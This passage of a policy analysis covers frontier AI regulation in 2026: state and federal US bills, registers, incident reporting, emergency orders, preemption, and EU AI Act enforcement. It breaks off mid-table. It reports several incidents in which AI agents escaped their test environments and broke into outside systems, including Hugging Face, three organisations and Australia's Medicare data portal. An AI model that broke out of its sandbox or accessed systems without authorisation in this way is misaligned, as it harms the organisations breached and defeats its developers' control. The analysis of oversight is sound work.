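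The report warns that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It points out that AI models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and it expects such events to become more frequent and more serious. Like New York's definition, California's definition of a critical safety incident covers thefts and loss of control only if they cause injury. A developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 without ever reporting a break-in of the kind the report describes, and a low number of incident reports would be weak evidence of how many dangerous events had occurred.

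Compliance is hardest to check for models that stay inside a company. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model, but both laws define deployment as making the model available to a third party, so a purely internal model never requires a report. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and then rapidly improves itself. That work would take place on internal models, and the state receives only a confidential summary about these, written by the developer.

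## 2026: the dispute over a federal authority in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rejects mandatory licensing. The threshold for a "covered model" is classified, so outsiders cannot tell which models the order applies to.

The order needed no vote in Congress, and it can let officials see a model before its release. But a later president could revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. It also didn't stop the government from using compulsion. Ten days later, officials barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. No statute written for AI set out when they could do this, how long the ban could last or how the company could appeal.

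### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It ran to nearly 300 pages, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the later bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft covered subjects from AI literacy to international standards, but its rules on frontier models mattered most to many developers.

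CAISI was central to those rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes how the draft would have established CAISI in law, authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. CAISI, which works by consent, would have continued to evaluate AI systems. It would also have received incident reports and licensed the private organisations that audit developers, which would have made it, in part, an AI safety authority.

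The draft did not include a register of AI systems. Its closest provision was a pilot scheme in which NIST would design a template for documenting a model's name, developer, release date and similar facts. The draft also directed the government to form coalitions with like-minded countries on technical standards. China could join only if the US Trade Representative certified that it complied with world trade rules.

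On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a much shorter bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It keeps the draft's approach to frontier models but changes most of the details.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Federal office | CAISI, with $100 million a year | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with no stated budget |
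| Test for a "large" developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI, over three years |
| Register of developers | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who must hire a licensed verifier | All large developers | Only very large developers |
| Emergency orders | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
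| State laws displaced | Those aimed specifically at developing AI models, for three years | Those on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date |

The loss of whistleblower protection weakens the rest of the bill, because an official who receives only a company's own account has few ways other than employee reports to learn that it is false. Under the June draft, a worker punished for reporting a breach of federal AI law could have got the job back with double back pay. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, points out that FRONTIER creates a confidential channel for anyone to report an incident, but an employee could use it and then be fired.

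### What a developer would have to file

Section 4(k) of the bill would create the register. A large frontier developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it had a current disclosure statement on file and had paid a fee. The duty would start a year after the bill became law, or 90 days after a company first qualified as large, whichever came later. The statement would have to give the company's names, the addresses of its offices in the United States, its main owners and three contacts. These requirements match New York's almost word for word.

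Like New York's, the statement describes the company but not its models. A developer would have to renew the statement every year, or sooner if the information in it changed or the developer transferred ownership of a frontier model, but would never have to name that model. Officials would publish a list of the companies that had filed, without their contact details.

The federal register might be weaker than New York's in one respect. New York's law lets its officials demand "all the information" they want in a developer's disclosure statement, which could include a list of models. The House bill lets the Under Secretary prescribe the statement's "form and manner". The bill expressly allows regulations requiring more facts in incident reports, but has no such clause for disclosure statements. A developer asked to list its unreleased models could therefore argue that Congress had not authorised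 the request.

A company that failed to register, filed false information or paid its fee late would owe $10,000 a day. That is ten times New York's rate, but only $3.65 million a year. To count as large, a developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI in the preceding three years, or about $333 million a year on average. A year's penalty would cost the smallest company on the register about 1% of its annual AI spending, and the biggest companies, which spend at least ten times as much, at most about 0.1%.

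The bill may contain a much stronger penalty for the same offence. Section 4(j) sets a fine of up to $1 million a day for violating any part of section 4, which includes the duty to register. If that fine applies, a year without registering could cost $365 million, more than the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer spends on AI in an average year. But courts often hold that a specific penalty displaces a general one, so a company would have a good argument that it owed only $10,000 a day. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction to enforce the section. This might matter more than either fine, because an order to stop operating a model until the company registered would hurt even a company that could easily afford $3.65 million.

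### Duties that grow with size

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, counting the revenue and spending of their affiliates over the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model it deploys; report critical safety incidents |
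| Large | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, have an annual audit, and send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Also hire a licensed verifier |

The spending tests follow the advice that Ball and Ramakrishnan gave in 2025, though the bill also keeps the compute threshold they distrusted. These tests should cover some companies that New York misses. A laboratory with $100 million in yearly sales and heavy research costs would be exempt from New York's register but could easily qualify for the federal one. A laboratory with no sales would still be exempt from both. The revenue test seems unnecessary, since a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI can afford to register.

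The bill goes well beyond the state laws on incidents. California and New York count the theft of a model, or loss of control over it, only if someone is hurt. Under the federal bill, unauthorised access to a model's parameters or loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it had occurred. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) reports that one of the sponsors, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week. However, the bill does not define loss of control, so a company could dispute whether a brief escape from a test counts.

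### Private verifiers with public licences

Every large developer would need an annual audit, but the auditor would check only whether the company had followed its own framework, however weak that framework was. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the auditor would need basic competence but no licence.

The bill goes further only for very large developers. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff, and its work would cover models used only internally. It would report to the government and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it was addressing any faults, and the verifier another seven to state whether that response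 was adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

For the biggest companies, these reports could supply most of the information missing from the register. A verifier that examined internal models every six months would know which ones existed, and officials could read the verifier's supporting papers.

However, the standard it must apply could let a very profitable or medically useful model carry more risk of mass death than a less useful one. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. There is no agreed way to measure the benefits or the risk. Each verifier would propose its own tests, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate.

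The bill doesn't expressly require a developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations. The developer must describe its response truthfully, and the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is compulsory. Verifiers would also be paid by the developers they judge, which is an awkward position. To counter this, the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had warned of the fault and the developer had ignored it. But the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That may persuade firms to take on the work, but it would also remove one reason to be careful.

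Timing is also a difficulty, because the duty to hire a verifier starts one year after the government first licenses one that can take on a client. If nobody suitable applies, the duty never starts. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the government must do the checking at first because no private market for it exists, then hand it over gradually while keeping the power to step in. That order seems better than the bill's. The bill instead asks the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on how the market is developing.

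### Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk means a present or impending danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The order could cover development and internal use as well as release. It could also be narrow, barring only one group of users or requiring a particular safeguard.

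The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too close. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. Before it expired, the Secretary could replace it with a final order, which would require a written finding and last 90 days. Each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time. A company could lose the use of a model for about four and a half months before the first renewal.

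Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover altered versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, new models trained largely on the original's output. This would stop a developer from evading the order by retraining the model a little and releasing it under another name. The order would do less to restrict open models, because it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded a copy would probably be free to keep using it.

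The limited role of the courts is probably the most worrying feature for developers. A company could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. It could then challenge the final order in only one federal court in Washington, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The Secretary, a political appointee, would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule the advice. The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one, so a Secretary could avoid this requirement by not publishing any.

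In return, developers would gain some protection from improvised orders. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause could have changed the Anthropic case in June only if the government had cited such a risk, since it would not apply to restrictions based on other grounds, such as export controls.

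A rival bill introduced on the same day may conflict with that clause. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to act against dangerous systems and require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. If both bills passed unchanged, FRONTIER's clause could block the Homeland Security power unless the other bill expressly referred to it. FRONTIER does not require developers to maintain a working shutdown, though an emergency order would do little against a model that its developer cannot stop.

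Officials can use either power only if they know about the model. Under FRONTIER, they would learn a good deal about the internal models of very large developers from the verifiers, and something about those of large developers from the quarterly summaries. They would learn nothing about a smaller company's unreleased model unless an incident occurred.

### An office with little behind it

The bill gives the Under Secretary many duties but says little about the post except that the Commerce Secretary will appoint its holder. It authorises no budget and gives no special power to hire technical experts. The fees that large developers pay may cover only the cost of running the register. Yet within 180 days the office would have to write minimum standards for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a changed model needs a new report. Senator Romney's 2024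 bill had set aside $50 million for a comparable office, and the June draft offered CAISI $100 million a year.

FRONTIER does not mention CAISI. CAISI, which has the most experience testing frontier models for the US government, would continue to work by agreement with companies, while a new office, also in the Commerce Department, would get the legal powers. One advantage of this split is that a company may speak more freely to testers who cannot fine it. But the new office would need people who can tell whether a verifier's methods are any good, and the bill does not explain where they would come from.

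Other members of Congress had a different plan for CAISI. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would have created a Center for AI Security and Innovation under an Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Innovation. If Congress passed both that text and FRONTIER, the Commerce Department would have one under secretary for testing and another for regulation.

Requiring CAISI to evaluate models would not settle the dispute either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June markup by a policy think tank, reviews a separate framework that, unlike FRONTIER and the June draft, would require CAISI to carry out an evaluation before each release. CAISI could not block a model under this framework, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute concludes that the rule would be only as strong as CAISI's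 staff and tools. It adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

FRONTIER would let a Secretary stop a release but provides for no testers, while the other framework provides for testers without the power to stop one. Testing would be useful even without that power, because the results could supply the evidence for an emergency order.

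Critics also object to how the thresholds can change. The Under Secretary may raise the figures for compute, revenue and spending, and must consider doing so at least every two years, but may never lower them. Under the bill, the office must choose figures that cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, and must take account of more efficient training, which is usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. As methods improve, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using much less compute and have no obligations under the bill, and only Congress could change that.

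The sponsors want to protect small companies from rules that gradually expand to cover them. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the bill for covering only a handful of companies and leaving startups alone. That aim is fair, but the spending tests already protect small companies. A small firm that crossed the compute threshold would still not have to register or hire a verifier, so letting the office lower that threshold would mostly add reports on new models and incidents.

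### Whether federal law should replace the states' laws

Preemption has caused the most bitter argument. In June, a safety group objected in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". She meant that states can now add to one another's protections, but under the draft none could go further than Congress had.

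The July bill addresses part of the complaint. It would block only new substantive state requirements for developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still pass laws to protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and apply their ordinary criminal, privacy and consumer laws. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on frontier AI auditing, welcomed the narrower clause and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, but asked for further improvements.

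But the narrower clause never expires, and it is aimed at the laws most relevant to frontier models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. New York would probably lose its register too, because the clause on outside verification mentions "registration" as a condition of developing a model. The state would also lose its broad power to ask developers for more information, which is currently the most likely legal route to an American list of frontier models.

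The clause bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, and New York could argue that duties already in force when the bill passed were not new. The sponsors clearly intend the clause to cover those duties too, but a court would have to decide how much weight to give their summary of the bill.

A single federal standard would avoid what Scott Peters, a California Democrat, calls a "fifty-state patchwork". Without one, a developer that loses control of a model may have to work out three states' definitions and deadlines during the emergency. A federal office could also combine the reports it receives with secret intelligence, which a state financial regulator is unlikely to see. The federal rules would be stricter in several ways than the state laws they replaced. They would cover thefts that have hurt nobody, impose daily fines and require audits that New York and California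 do not.

States would keep some role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue developers, although a state's case would have to wait if the federal government also sued. A state attorney general who distrusted a lenient administration in Washington could therefore still act. But states would lose the power to write better rules if they found the federal ones did not work.

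That loss would matter less if the federal office were certain to do its job. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace state laws when the federal version might not survive review. The bill's timing adds to the risk. Because the bill sets no later date for preemption, states would have to stop enforcing their laws as soon as it passed. Federal registration and safety frameworks would not be due for another year, and verification would take longer still. Congress could remove much of this objection by adding one sentence that kept each state duty in force until its federal replacement was working.

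### The Senate talks and the SAFE AI Act

The House referred FRONTIER to the Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and to the Science Committee for the parts within that committee's jurisdiction. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee.

By then attention had moved to the Senate, where members of both parties were negotiating their own bill. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called it the bill most likely to lead to action that year, but reported disagreements over how far it should go. Rozen (2026) wrote in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the bill would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role. Reuters (2026) explained in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic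 Risks* that the Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a "duty of care".

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The blocking power comes close to the licensing that the June order rejected, and it would amount to licensing if developers had to wait for the government's answer before releasing a model. If developers did not have to wait, officials could act only against models they had heard about, so the draft would need to require developers to report their models to the government.

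A duty of care does not go out of date when training methods change, as detailed rules can, but it gives a company no clear idea of what will satisfy the government. FRONTIER's requirements are clearer, but a developer can meet most of its deadlines and formats without being especially careful. The two approaches could be combined, and a register would help the Secretary decide which companies to ask for proof.

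The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. Lawsuits can compensate victims and make companies more careful, but they do not give officials information about a model before it causes harm.

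On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California), Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah) offered another alternative, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), outlines compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but does not mention a register.

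Much of that resembles FRONTIER, but the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", the opposite of what Haworth had complained about in the June draft. Developers would have to meet federal requirements and those of any state that adopted stronger ones. The dispute does not split strictly along party lines, as Maloy supports the bill and specifically wants to leave room for Utah to set its own rules.

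The SAFE AI Act was still an outline in late November, and Beyer said the sponsors were seeking advice on the text. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses, as Romney's bill did two years earlier. New York's duty to register takes effect on 1 January 2027.

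## August 2026: the EU begins to enforce its duty to notify models

Any company that offers a frontier model in the EU already has to report the model to an authority, a step that neither New York's law nor the FRONTIER Act would require. The duty comes from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and took effect on 2 August 2025. For the first year, the European Commission could do little to a developer that ignored the duty. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

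The Commission acts through its AI Office, which has sole authority to enforce the rules on these models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A developer therefore files once for the whole EU instead of in each member state.

### How Article 51 sorts models

The Act puts modest duties on nearly every developer of a general-purpose AI model. The developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A model that can only play chess or transcribe speech does not count, however much compute was used to train it.

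Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent in capability or impact, whatever its training compute. For example, it could designate a small model that stays below the threshold because its developer trained it on a larger model's output.

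A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can help the AI Office find such models by sending it a formal alert. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page names the members, most of whom work at universities. They include Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Venice statement.

The Commission can also adjust the 10^25 threshold without a new law. It could lower the threshold if developers learned to train dangerous models with less compute. FRONTIER would forbid the American Under Secretary to do this.

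### Two weeks to file one number

The two-week period for notifying the Commission can begin before training starts. Companies reserve computers long before a large training run, so the Commission expects a developer whose advance estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations to notify it straight away. A developer with a lower estimate must keep counting the computation it uses for as long as it trains the model, including after release.

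Under the guidelines, a notification should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the developer arrived at it. McKernon and colleagues wanted far more on their form, but the AI Office can get much of the rest later, because developers must provide their technical documentation on request. This documentation covers the model's architecture, training, testing, data and energy use.

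Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, also submit their safety framework and a report on each model. Everything goes through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

Publishing a model's parameters does not excuse its developer from notifying. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but only if they pose no systemic risk. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a model on the market there.

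The Act gives developers more time to comply for older models. If a model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, its developer has until 2 August 2027. The guidelines apply this later deadline to the model throughout its life, including later versions from the same training run. A company could therefore apparently release a much-improved version from the same run in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply.

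### Disputing the classification

A developer can use its notification to argue that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk, but the burden of proof is on the developer. Its most promising argument is that the model is much less capable than the leading models. Test scores can support this, as can forecasts of those scores if the model is unfinished. The Commission will also consider how far the model is above the threshold. By late 2026, when some developers had trained models with more than 10^26 operations, the developer of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 would have had a reasonable case, but would have needed better evidence for a model trained with 4.8 × 10^25.

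The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a model harmless. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests is still a model with systemic risk. This seems right, because safeguards can fail, and the heavier duties exist partly to check whether they work.

Article 52 gives the Commission no deadline for its decision, but the developer must meet the heavier duties in the meantime, so it can't delay them by filing a weak argument. Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must show the developer a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the argument, the heavier duties end then, though the developer must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially.

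A developer whose model the Commission has designated as equivalent to the leading models can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. If the request fails, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again. If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model and the Commission discovers it, the Commission can designate the model and fine the developer for the failure.

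### The missing list and the other database

The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, sets no date for the first version. Searches of the Commission's website in early December 2026 found no list, though they may have missed one, and its page on how to file notifications doesn't mention one. Several unofficial websites publish their own lists, but these aren't evidence of which models the Commission has classified.

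In September 2026 the Commission also declined to comment on which versions of the models then in the news were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Without the list, nobody outside the Commission can check whether developers are notifying their models. The duty to publish a summary of training data is easier to monitor because the summaries are public. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab counted 39 summaries in the first week of enforcement and judged that about 20 more models should have had one. If so, around a third of the models that needed a summary lacked one a year after the duty began.

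Even a complete list would probably leave out models still in training, since a developer could fairly call their existence a trade secret. Officials would have the notifications, but the public would learn little about internal models from the list.

This list has a different purpose from the EU database for high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems are those that companies make for sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists, for example, software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Such a system may run on a very small model, and a frontier model doesn't belong in the database merely because it is powerful.

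| | Notification of models | Database of high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| What the company files | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | An AI system for a sensitive use |
| What triggers the duty | More than 10^25 training operations | The intended use, such as hiring or lending |
| Who files | The model's developer | The company that provides the system |
| When | Within two weeks, sometimes before training begins | Before the system goes on the market |
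| Start of the rules | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | December 2027 |

The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The delay did not affect the rules for frontier models.

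### What the AI Office can do with a notification

Four articles of the Act contain the powers that began on 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets the AI Office demand documents and information. A developer that refuses can be fined for the refusal alone, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model, even before its release. Article 93 covers corrective measures, from better safeguards to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

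Article 101 limits fines to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission could therefore impose a substantial fine on a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells very little.

The Commission can recall a model from the EU market, but that would not by itself stop an American company from using the model in its own offices.

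The guidelines promise a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach", with informal contact while a model is still in training. If a company signs the code of practice, the AI Office will mostly check whether it is following the code, and may count that in its favour when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign must explain how else they comply, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

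The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for employees of AI companies to report breaches, and another for businesses that build products on someone else's model. As in New York, tips from employees may be the best check on what a developer files.

### The duty to report serious incidents

Developers of models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Reports are due "without undue delay", a phrase the European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats from the Act, which doesn't set a deadline in days.

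The AI Office interprets the duty more broadly than New York and California define theirs. It counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, such as theft of the model's parameters or the model copying them out itself. A theft counts even if nobody is hurt, unlike in those two states. The AI Office also counts any malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms the Act lists for ordinary AI systems, such as a death or serious damage to property.

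It is less clear whether a developer must report that its model has attacked someone else. The guidelines mention cyberattacks only as an example of breaches related to the model or its infrastructure. A developer could argue that this means attacks on its own systems, and that a break-in by its model elsewhere counts only if it caused one of the listed harms. The Commission could reply that an attack carried out by a model is plainly related to that model. This second reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the wording allows both.

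### The first requests and the people behind them

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Until then, Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative. The Office assumed in its requests that companies had already worked out which rules applied to them, drafted their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their heavier duties on testing, risk reduction, incidents and cybersecurity.

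In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave more detail about the requests to the most advanced developers. The requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Officials would learn far more about a model's dangers from a good answer to that question than from the model's training compute.

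Critics doubt that the AI Office has enough people to read the answers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* had earlier counted 40 people working on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

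Virkkunen gave the count of 40 when asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on models such as Anthropic's Mythos. She pointed to help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos, and said that from August developers would have to answer requests and, where necessary, give officials access to their models. Her reply addresses legal powers better than staffing, since compulsory access is of little use without people who can test the models.

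The Commission has also sought expertise outside the Office, which is a reasonable way to get skills that are hard to hire. It has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser and invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including evaluating agents.

### The first enforcement test

The AI Office soon had a difficult case involving an OpenAI agent and an Anthropic model that had got out of their test environments during the summer of 2026. The OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and the Anthropic model broke into the systems of three other organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, urged developers to "get their house in order". He said the AI Act was now "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

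Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin relays from Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission wanted more detail, including whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on models escaping control.

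Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. By then, about four months had passed since its enforcement powers began. That is not slow for a case that could end in a large fine, since the companies have a right to defend themselves, but it would be far too slow if a model were still out of control.

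Lawyers question whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. In September, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) described similar doubts among legal experts, while the EU maintained that its existing rules gave regulators the tools they needed.

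The Commission has a reasonable counter-argument, because developers must assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its sale, and the guidelines apply this duty from the start of the main training run. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument is strongest if the agents ran on versions of models already on sale in the EU, because the Commission would treat the test and public versions as the same model. It is weaker for a model that had never been on the market, but a complete exemption for unreleased models would be hard to reconcile with Article 52, which requires developers to notify the Commission of some models before they finish training them.

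The timing of a breach could also make it harder to fine a company. OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The guidelines say the Commission will use fines against developers who are not fully compliant on 2 August 2026. A company might escape a fine for a breach that was over by then, but would have less of a defence if the weaknesses that led to it remained. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that is fined may therefore well ask the court to decide how far the research exemption extends.

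## June to November 2026: incidents across borders and Australia's plan for a regulator

Australia had no AI safety authority when, early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a government data portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another agency. It then got into the Medicare portal and took both public and non-public data.

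The direct damage was small. Stone (2026) explains in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that the portal is separate from patients' files and that the government found no evidence that the agent had reached any. The case mattered mainly because it was new. White describes it in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* as the first publicly disclosed instance of an AI agent entering a government website without human instruction. Nobody at OpenAI or in the government noticed at the time.

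### Ninety-five days

OpenAI found the breach because of another in July, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. That month Scimex, which collects scientists' comments on the news, published one about an OpenAI agent that had entered a startup's systems, almost certainly the Hugging Face case. The commentator argued that the danger had built up over a sequence of actions, so no single answer or test score could have captured it. The same system may also behave very differently with other tools, more time or weaker safeguards. If so, even with a detailed description of a model, officials will know little about what an agent built on it might do.

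After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. (These are Australian dates. It was still 18 June and 11 August in California, which is probably why published accounts differ by a day.)

On 10 September, OpenAI sent Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, a five-paragraph email about a "security vulnerability". The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read it the next afternoon and began examining it as a routine report of a software flaw. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Services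 Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York a day or two later.

| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
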